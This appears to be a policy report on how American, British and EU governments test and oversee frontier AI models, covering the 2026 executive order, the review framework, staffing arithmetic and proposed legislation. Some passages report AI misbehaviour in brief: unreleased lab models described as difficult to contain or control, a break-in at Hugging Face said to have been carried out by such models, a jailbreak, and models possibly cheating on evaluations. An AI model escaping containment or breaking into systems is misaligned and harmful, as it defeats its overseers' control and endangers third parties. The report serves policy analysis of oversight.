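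OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. They promised access to major new models before and after release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

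Testing after release lets officials check that customers received the model the government examined, rather than a later version with weaker safeguards.

The 2024 agreements did not require anyone to publish test results, and they left out several frontier companies. The 2026 agreements covered more companies, but not all. In late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, according to *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review* (Hale, 2026).

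British arrangements are just as informal. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is "voluntary, not legally binding", and lists things that their cooperation "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* is more definite, promising UK AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models and information about "indicators of accelerating AI progress". These indicators could help officials estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research, which they can't learn from testing a model.

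A lab that stopped cooperating under a non-binding memorandum might anger ministers, but it wouldn't breach a contract. Governments can also change the terms. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Labs have reasons to keep cooperating. The AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that one purpose of its testing is to help developers strengthen their systems. Labs get expert help finding weaknesses before criminals do. Voluntary access is therefore most dependable when the tests help the lab and least so when the results might delay a valuable product.

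### How Executive Order 14409 works

The president's order of 2 June 2026 added a second American route for testing models before release. The White House text gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a threshold score.
2. A lab can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
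3. The lab can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The lab and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step after the first depends on the lab's consent. The NSA could test a model already on sale, but it can't assess an unreleased model unless someone gives it access. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the criteria, because they are classified. The Federation of American Scientists adds that there are no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners either.

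The threshold determines which models the government asks to see, not which ones are safe to release. The order also sets no procedure for officials who find something alarming during the 30 days. They could ask the lab to wait, but if it refused, their only fast remedy would probably be another export-control letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. CAISI's remit included biological risks, but Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter noted that CAISI had no role in the order. The order does require consultation with the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

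### What has happened since August

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Three days later they went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). But they planned to share the details only with participating companies (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare.

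Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that a covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either term (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did.

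The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It therefore leaves out the models whose release nobody can reverse.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Late versions give more relevant results because they are closer to what customers will use, but by then the lab's own staff may have been using the model for months.

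The secrecy also makes it hard to tell who takes part. Attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to anything, and companies with less advanced models will probably be left out. OpenAI worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google shared its cybersecurity model 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. Both reviews took place before the framework was ready. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to follow the same approach, so those companies may have carried on as before.

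Conner also asks whether the framework prevents labs from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose access because of a rule it has never seen. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if there is such a restriction, it did not stop OpenAI from sharing that model.

### Does compulsion make labs share less?

Four days after the export order of 12 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quoted an anonymous cyber law expert who warned that the order could damage voluntary cooperation. The expert asked why other developers would want to collaborate if Anthropic believed that inaccurate government tests had led to such drastic action. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that blunt restrictions could push workarounds into "less transparent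 channels".

How much the order should worry other labs depends partly on what caused it. Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, said it was based on the government's own evaluation. If so, any early access Anthropic gave government testers might have contributed to the order. But if the cause was the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found, refusing to cooperate with the government wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because Amazon would have found the jailbreak anyway.

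In the following weeks labs gave the government more access, at least in public. Anthropic promised earlier access to its most capable models. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" but complied, and by 8 July the administration had approved a wide release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the export order implicitly threatened every lab, making the framework voluntary "in name only".

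The threat was probably not the only reason the labs cooperated. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that sources at leading labs told Axios before the order that they were already cooperating, both to avoid "more draconian steps" and to get cyber tools to defenders sooner.

Outsiders can see whether a lab submits a model for review, but they usually can't see whether it has kept quiet about a flaw. Suppose a lab discovers a serious weakness in a model already on sale, and a government shutdown of the model would cost the lab $500 million. If the lab reports the weakness, there is a 10% chance that officials will shut the model down, for an expected cost of $50 million. If it says nothing, there is a 4% chance that someone else will report the weakness and officials will shut the model down, for an expected cost of $20 million. The lab therefore has a financial reason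 to stay silent.

A legal duty to report could change that, but only if the fine exceeded $750 million. The lab would pay it only in the 4% of cases in which someone else reported the weakness, so a smaller fine would not make up the $30 million difference. The maximum penalties in the three state laws are $1 million to $3 million per violation.

Officials could also encourage reporting by promising labs a reasonable time to repair any flaw they report. If this cut the chance of a shutdown after a report from 10% to 3%, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $15 million, and the lab would do better to report even without a fine. Congress could combine such a promise with a duty to report.

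The case for a legal duty holds even if labs aren't unusually secretive. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos, though no regulator could have forced it to. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that the next company might choose differently, and that a government should not depend on a company's goodwill when so much is at stake. A common duty would also stop a lab from gaining an advantage by refusing tests that its rivals accept.

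The fear that labs will share less is therefore a better argument against unpredictable orders than against compulsion in general. Labs would have less reason to hide information if they knew in advance what they must report and what officials might do with it. But they could still comply grudgingly. A law that requires a lab to provide a model for 30 days can't easily make the lab's best engineers suggest a test that officials haven't thought of.

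### Models that stay inside the company

Under Executive Order 14409, the 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the lab never has to enter the process. According to Mills, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

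The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check how powerful or uncontrollable the models are. But the companies did not dispute in their replies that such models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

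The summer's Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point, because unreleased models carried it out. Thieves could also steal an internal model's weights, or an employee could misuse the model. If the model is good at research, it could help the lab build a more capable successor before any government has tested the first one.

A lab can also make money from a model without releasing it. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving outsiders some of the benefits through products for science, mathematics and business. This might be safer than releasing the models to everyone. But if officials reviewed only released models, they would not review the ones kept inside.

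Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic itself disclosed in a risk report that August. Anthropic said its staff used the model, which it called Model 2, heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in previous reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in the models' capabilities. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

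A government that read this report would know to ask about Model 2. But Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. If labs had to notify officials of every version, a small agency might overlook the important ones. A more useful rule might require notice when a lab starts using a model widely among its staff or gives the model access to sensitive systems.

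Few existing rules would require a lab to tell a government about an internal model. California's law comes closest. It requires large labs to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use. But a summary may leave out details a tester would need, and it goes to the state's emergency services office, which has no power to demand the model. The EU requires labs to notify it of their most advanced models during development, but a lab could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover a model it never puts on the market.

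The federal government has had no comparable requirement since President Trump rescinded President Biden's reporting rule, under which it could have learned of a model that a lab never released. The September accord covers models during training as well as use, but the reports go to the company's board. Britain might learn about an internal model through its memoranda with the labs, if a lab chose to mention it.

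### Whistleblowers and legal demands

An employee can tell the authorities about a danger that the company has kept quiet. California's law protects safety staff who do this, and Illinois's will from January 2027, but New York's does not. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan as saying that the most powerful labs should not be able to silence whistleblowers, and that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems.

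Mills's report shows that people who know about the labs' internal models are willing to talk, at least anonymously and to a journalist. But a journalist can't demand the test results or examine the model. If the same people went to a regulator with those powers, the regulator could check their claims.

Whistleblowers are an unreliable substitute for regular reporting. An employee may know about one alarming test but not the five that contradicted it, or may wrongly assume that management has dealt with the problem. Few companies train frontier models, so someone who reports an employer may struggle to find similar work even if the law prevents the employer from firing them. Employees who own shares in a lab could also lose money if their warning delayed a release.

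When officials have the power to demand records, oversight depends less on individual employees taking personal risks. The European Commission used such powers in the autumn, after deciding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. Britain's proposed inspection clause would give its government similar leverage, and an American president could restore reporting on large training runs under the Defense Production Act.

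But officials have to know what to ask for. A lab asked for "all evaluations before release" could leave out tests on a model it doesn't plan to release without lying. An employee could tell officials which model to ask about, and officials could then use a legal demand to get records that confirm or disprove the tip. Officials also need the skill and persistence to follow up, which the SEC lacked in the Madoff case.

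## Can governments act as fast as frontier AI changes?

Records that officials obtain from a lab soon go out of date because labs replace their models so quickly. METR, an evaluation organisation, tracks the pace of improvement using a measure called the time horizon. By November 2026, the best public models had a time horizon of roughly 27 hours, meaning they had about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months.

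These figures come mostly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, and progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's.

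New models also arrive often. On 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). But Neon scored only one point higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' main index, and its biggest advantages were price and speed. A regulator that treated every release as a new danger would waste much of its time.

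### How long laws and rules take

In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run essential services, such as power and water, to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. The reports go to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but companies don't have to file them until CISA has written a rule defining which companies and attacks the law covers.

CISA proposed a cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). It moved the target to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025), then to September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. By then, more than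 four and a half years after CIRCIA, the law requiring the rule, had passed, only federal civilian agencies had to report attacks to CISA.

Much of the delay has been over definitions. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) lists the proposal's four criteria, and companies must report an attack that meets any of them. One is "significant operational disruption", and companies can argue for years about what counts as significant. Commenters warned that the definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). In February 2026 CISA was still asking whether the rule should depend on a company's size, and a lapse in government funding then delayed the meetings it had planned to get feedback.

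Some of this delay may have been useful, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports can easily overlook a serious one. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that AI laws that depend on the phrase "critical safety incident" may have the same problem.

European legislation has been no quicker. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. In May 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies for the technical standards that companies would use to comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, which was one reason the EU postponed those rules.

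American states have legislated faster, but their laws often take effect late. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, 18 months before it begins in January 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times by then, and the first audits will cover models that can handle tasks 32 times as long. Even if Naam is right and progress at real work is much slower, say one doubling a year, models would have improved more than sixteenfold since Congress passed the cyberattack law.

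A legal duty to report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers could make sense for many generations of models, but test methods and numerical thresholds go out of date much faster. UK AISI took five months to build its hardest cyber range, and OpenAI's newest models beat it on their first attempt.

### Noticing, deciding and changing the rules

Governments can be slow to notice a danger, slow to decide what to do about it, or slow to change the rules so that they can act. The remedy depends on which of these is causing the delay.

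EU officials found out about the Hugging Face break-in late, and only from a blog post, so a faster procedure for issuing orders wouldn't have helped them.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had an alarming estimate of the risk and the power to ground the fleet, but it waited until after the second crash to do so. The European Commission may be in a similar position with OpenAI and Anthropic. It has known about their models' break-ins since the summer and has so far announced only requests for information.

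After the Texas freeze of 2011, federal staff identified the problem and recommended a solution, but mandatory standards for power plants took another ten years. Governments are at the same stage with models that labs use only internally. Officials know these models exist and roughly what they would ask about them, but few laws let them require labs to answer.

Noticing is likely to get slower as models improve, because longer tasks take longer to turn into tests. To find out how hard a task is, evaluators usually pay skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year, the equivalent tasks will take 320 hours each, and testing them the same way could cost more than the US testing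 centre's entire annual allocation of $10 million. Extra money couldn't speed this up much, because a 320-hour task takes one person eight weeks of full-time work.

### How many people would reviews need?

Suppose labs release 30 frontier models a year, and a team of ten people needs four weeks to review each one. The reviews would take 120 team-weeks. If the releases were spread evenly over 48 working weeks, that would require 2.5 teams, or 25 people.

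But five models might arrive together, and officials might have only 30 days to review them. Each team could finish only one review in that time, so the agency would need five teams, or 50 people. With 36 people, the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit in August, it could form only three full teams and would leave two of the five models unreviewed.

If an agency had 50 reviewers, reviews would fill only half their time over the year. They could spend the other half building tests, though a budget committee might see the spare capacity as wasteful.

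Automation would reduce the average workload faster than it would reduce the peak. The table below varies only how long each review takes.

| Time per review | Teams busy on average | Teams needed if five models arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 2.5 | 5 |
| Three weeks | 1.9 | 5 |
| Two weeks | 1.25 | 3 |
| One week | 0.6 | 2 |

Cutting a review from four weeks to three saves a quarter of the work but doesn't reduce the number of teams needed at the peak, because a team still can't fit two reviews into 30 days.

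METR's own work shows why it may be hard to make evaluations much faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, running its time-horizon tests on a model should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

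Models are not yet much help with designing the tests. METR asked models to propose new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agency could therefore automate much of the routine running of tests before it could automate their design, which needs its best people.

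Officials could also save time by giving minor updates a shorter check. If two of the five models needed only a week each, one team could handle both, and the agency would need four teams instead of five. This is risky because a small update can be worse than the model it replaces, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The consequence of a missed review deadline matters as much as the number of reviewers. OpenAI proposed in June that federal evaluators should test models before release, but that a lab could go ahead if the evaluators missed the deadline. Khan argues that the strength of such a rule depends on the evaluators' capacity. Under this rule, the agency with three teams in the example above would let two models through unexamined. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, the public would be safer, but labs would have to wait because the government had hired too few people.

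### Ways to act faster, and what they cost

Emergency orders are the fastest tool. Commerce's order of June 2026 took two models offline within hours. But officials who act in hours have little time to check their evidence, and a mistaken order hurts everyone who relies on the model. A law could limit that harm by making each order expire after, say, two weeks unless officials published their reasons and an independent body agreed. Officials might then have to lift an order before they had finished investigating a real danger.

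Legislators can avoid some delay by writing a general duty into law and letting an agency update the detailed standards. The agency could then replace an outdated cyber test without a new statute. But Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most technical knowledge. American law normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain its choice. These steps make it harder for one lab to write the standard privately, but they take time, as CISA's cyberattack rule shows.

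One compromise is to let an agency issue a temporary standard immediately and consult on it afterwards. Companies would have to follow the standard, including any mistakes in it, until the agency corrected them, so this works best for changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new test or reporting form. It would be a poor way to decide how a lab should design its models.

Governments could also write their response into law before the danger appears. For example, the law could require a lab to protect a model's weights against foreign spies once the model can break into a well-defended network without help. The duty would begin as soon as testing showed that a model could do this, with no new vote or rulemaking. A capability threshold like this one also tracks danger better than the computing thresholds in current laws, because a lab may find a way to train a dangerous model with less computing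 power.

The drawback is that the law depends on the accuracy of the measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, found that one plausible kind of systematic error could make horizon estimates 2.3 times too high or too low. If extra security duties began at a time horizon of 40 hours and a model scored 27, its true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and nobody could be sure whether it had crossed the threshold.

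At the current pace, models improve by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so that error might make the duty begin about four months early or late. That is much better than a statute that arrives years late. ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he did the analysis.

Legislators would still need to choose the steps between thresholds carefully. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that it is much easier for a model to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of the time horizon therefore don't represent equal increases in ability, let alone in danger. Labs would also have a reason to keep a model's score just below a threshold, so officials would need to run the test themselves.

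Continuous monitoring could help officials notice problems that a single review before release would miss. Bailey recommends it because the risk continues after a model goes on sale. Officials could follow changes in a model's safeguards, look for patterns in reported incidents, and see how widely a lab uses its unreleased models. But this would take permanent staff and regular access to commercially sensitive information.

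METR has tried something close to this inside a lab. In autumn 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually good access, and found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders couldn't check them against the full evidence. METR thought much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a government monitor that saw all of it might still struggle to decide what it meant.

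### Does review hold back useful technology?

Opponents of mandatory review argue that delay also does harm. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them, but attackers might find them first while the model is in review. Patients also lose if a review delays a model that would help researchers develop a drug.

The June order partly supports this objection. The trusted partners who used Mythos 5 for defensive security work lost access to it for at least two weeks. The voluntary federal scheme has a similar flaw. Trusted partners get a model only after a review of up to 30 days, so the people who would use it to repair software have to wait too.

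Governments could fix much of this by giving selected defenders access during the review. Companies already release some models in stages. Google made Gemini 4 Neon generally available but offered its cyber version through a more restricted route, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). However, early access makes theft or misuse of the model more likely, and small organisations such as rural hospitals may not be selected.

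A fixed delay would also keep customers behind by a constant amount, unless the reviews slowed the labs' research. If every model waited 30 days, customers would always have models about a month older than they could have had. At METR's current doubling rate, those models' time horizons would be about 17% shorter. The added delay could be close to zero if officials tested a model while the lab was finishing its own checks. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, and OpenAI released the model that same month.

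Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the review is to prevent something serious. Suppose holding back a model for a month costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, and the review might prevent a $100 billion disaster. The delay is worth it if the review has more than a 1% chance of preventing it. A chance that high seems unlikely for a small update that mainly makes a model cheaper, but more plausible for the first model that can break into well-defended networks without help.

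Reviewing a model before release is easier to justify when the release can't be reversed. If a problem appears after a week, a lab can withdraw a model from its own servers, so officials might reasonably allow the release and monitor it. That wouldn't work with published weights, because the lab can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

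## Which reforms are proposed, and what capacity does each need?

A review before release prevents harm only if someone can act on its findings. The main American proposals differ on who that should be, and therefore on what capacity the government needs.

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) on 10 June. Google followed on 25 June with a plan that Walker (2026) summarises in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. In July, Beier and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, proposed a federal licence. By early December, Congress also had before it the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues compare.

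| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The federal testing centre, CAISI, developing its methods with the labs | CAISI | Only the lab |
| Anthropic | The lab writes its own framework, and an agency sets rules for evaluators | The lab, then an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
| Google | An industry-backed body under federal oversight | Independent auditors, if the lab agrees | Nobody outside the lab, in Walker's outline |
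| Beier and MacCarthy | A neutral technical agency such as NIST | Approved independent auditors | A federal licensing body |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the labs | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations | The government |

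### A federal test without a veto

OpenAI wants Congress to make the testing centre CAISI (now called CAISSI) permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly. Once the centre had enough staff and secure computers, labs would have to let it test their most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the lab would still decide whether to release the model. The lab would only have to publish the findings and its response.

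Khan calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its flaws. Bad publicity might lead a lab to fix an ordinary fault. But if CAISI found that a model could help someone start a pandemic, publishing the finding wouldn't stop the release, and a lawsuit afterwards would come too late to prevent the deaths.

OpenAI would also let a lab go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so models would be most likely to go untested when the centre is busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. In the earlier example of three teams facing five models at once, a 30-day extension would give the teams time to test the two models that OpenAI's rule would let through.

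Another part of the blueprint might reduce this weakness. Federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a lab with government customers would have a reason to wait for CAISI even after the deadline.

Khan estimates that a House draft implied about $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its recent allocation. With that budget, the main difficulties would be hiring scarce experts and setting up classified computing, since running tests takes far less computing power than training a model.

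Even a well-staffed centre would lack some of the tests it needed. OpenAI prioritises measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, but there is no agreed way to do so. CAISI would develop one with the labs, using data that the labs supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. CAISI should therefore publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over them.

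### A veto with limits

Anthropic's plan covers labs that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test means the plan would cover a rich lab that gives its models away, which the state laws might not cover.

Each lab would test its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. It would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the lab's most capable models, and publish a review.

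A government agency could then act in any of four situations:

1. The lab has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The lab's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the lab or ban it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options that legislators could combine with limits, such as requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies.

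They could also bar the agency from acting on its own view of a model's risk. If its scientists thought a model could help make a pathogen and the evaluator disagreed, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or was rushed. Anthropic published this idea two days before the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline. This limit would have prevented officials from relying on their own unpublished evaluation, unless they used export-control law instead.

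An agency with these limits would need fewer scientists than CAISI would under OpenAI's plan, because it would check evaluations instead of running them. But it would depend on skilled evaluators outside government, and Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet. Labs would have six months after the law passed to start using an outside evaluator. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer a government agency that can also do the evaluations itself.

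The plan doesn't require an evaluator to finish before each release, so a dangerous model could be on sale for months before its first independent review. That would be too late if the lab had published the weights.

### An industry body or a licence

Google's proposal, outlined by Walker, is for an independent organisation to set safety standards, with industry backing and oversight by federal officials. The organisation would resemble FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers, but its audits would be voluntary, whereas brokers can't refuse a FINRA examination. That makes the proposal closer to the American power grid's reliability standards before 2005, which were also voluntary.

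The government could run Google's system with a small office that reads the organisation's standards and objects to weak ones. The organisation could probably update its tests faster than an agency. But if a lab refused an audit, officials would have no more power over it than they have now.

Beier and MacCarthy propose requiring a licence for every frontier model. An approved auditor would check the lab against standards for cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control. Serious violations would bring civil and criminal penalties. Approval would be automatic after a set time, as in American merger review.

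That resembles OpenAI's deadline, except that merger officials can extend the wait by demanding more information. A licensing office with the same power would need enough experts to identify within a few weeks which audits deserved a closer look. If the office lacked that power and missed the deadline, the release would again go ahead automatically.

Beier and MacCarthy also want Congress to hold export-control orders to the same standards as the licence. Otherwise an administration that disliked a licensing decision could ignore it and send a lab another export-control letter.

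### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft proposed twice-yearly audits of leading labs and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The freeze would not have covered state laws on how companies deploy AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

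Obernolte then moved parts of the plan separately. On 25 June the House science committee approved his bill to write the testing centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). On 23 July he, Trahan and others introduced the original FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would have set uniform national rules for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

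The Senate negotiated its own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 10 September people following the talks thought a proposal from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance before 2027. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes senators discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask labs to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would put the burden of proof on the labs, but officials would still need to know enough to reject an unconvincing answer.

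The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, Stan reported. Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders, objecting to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House that day, but news of the deadlock had come out early that morning, so the signing itself can't have caused it.

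Other bills would give the government one strong power but not the others a backstop needs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). To use that power, the department would need someone to tell it when a model had become an emergency. A bill described by the law firm King & Spalding has the opposite problem, because it would let the NSA test a model but wouldn't make the lab wait for the results. The lab would have to give the agency the model's weights and the software to run it, and the agency would have 21 days for its tests.

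Of the three December bills, SAFE would require the most government capacity. Its evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before the labs' own staff used them widely, so it would cover unreleased models that other rules miss. Placing ten evaluators in each of five labs would take 50 people and, at the $400,000 salary used earlier, cost twice the testing centre's recent allocation.

SAFE would also let the centre limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow or what goes into developing its models, such as computing power. The centre could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. To enforce that, officials would need continuous access to a lab's research records and a way to measure progress that the lab couldn't easily manipulate.

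The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months later. In the meantime, officials could stop a model before they had the standards or evaluators to judge it, much as they did in June.

The bills are unlikely to pass soon. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control Congress from January, but a bill also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

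### Licensed private verifiers

MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave most testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a lab's models or practices. The idea draws on earlier proposals for private regulators, one by Dean Ball and one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Winter and Bullock point out that both earlier proposals rely on a capable government office to license the private regulators or revoke the licences of bad ones.

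Such an office could be much smaller than one that tested every model itself. In the earlier example of 30 frontier models a year, an agency that tested everything needed five teams to handle five models arriving together. A single ten-person team could instead retest 12 of the 30, chosen at random. If private verifiers had wrongly approved four of the 30, the team would have about an 89% chance of retesting at least one of those four. If it retested only six models, the chance would fall to 61%.

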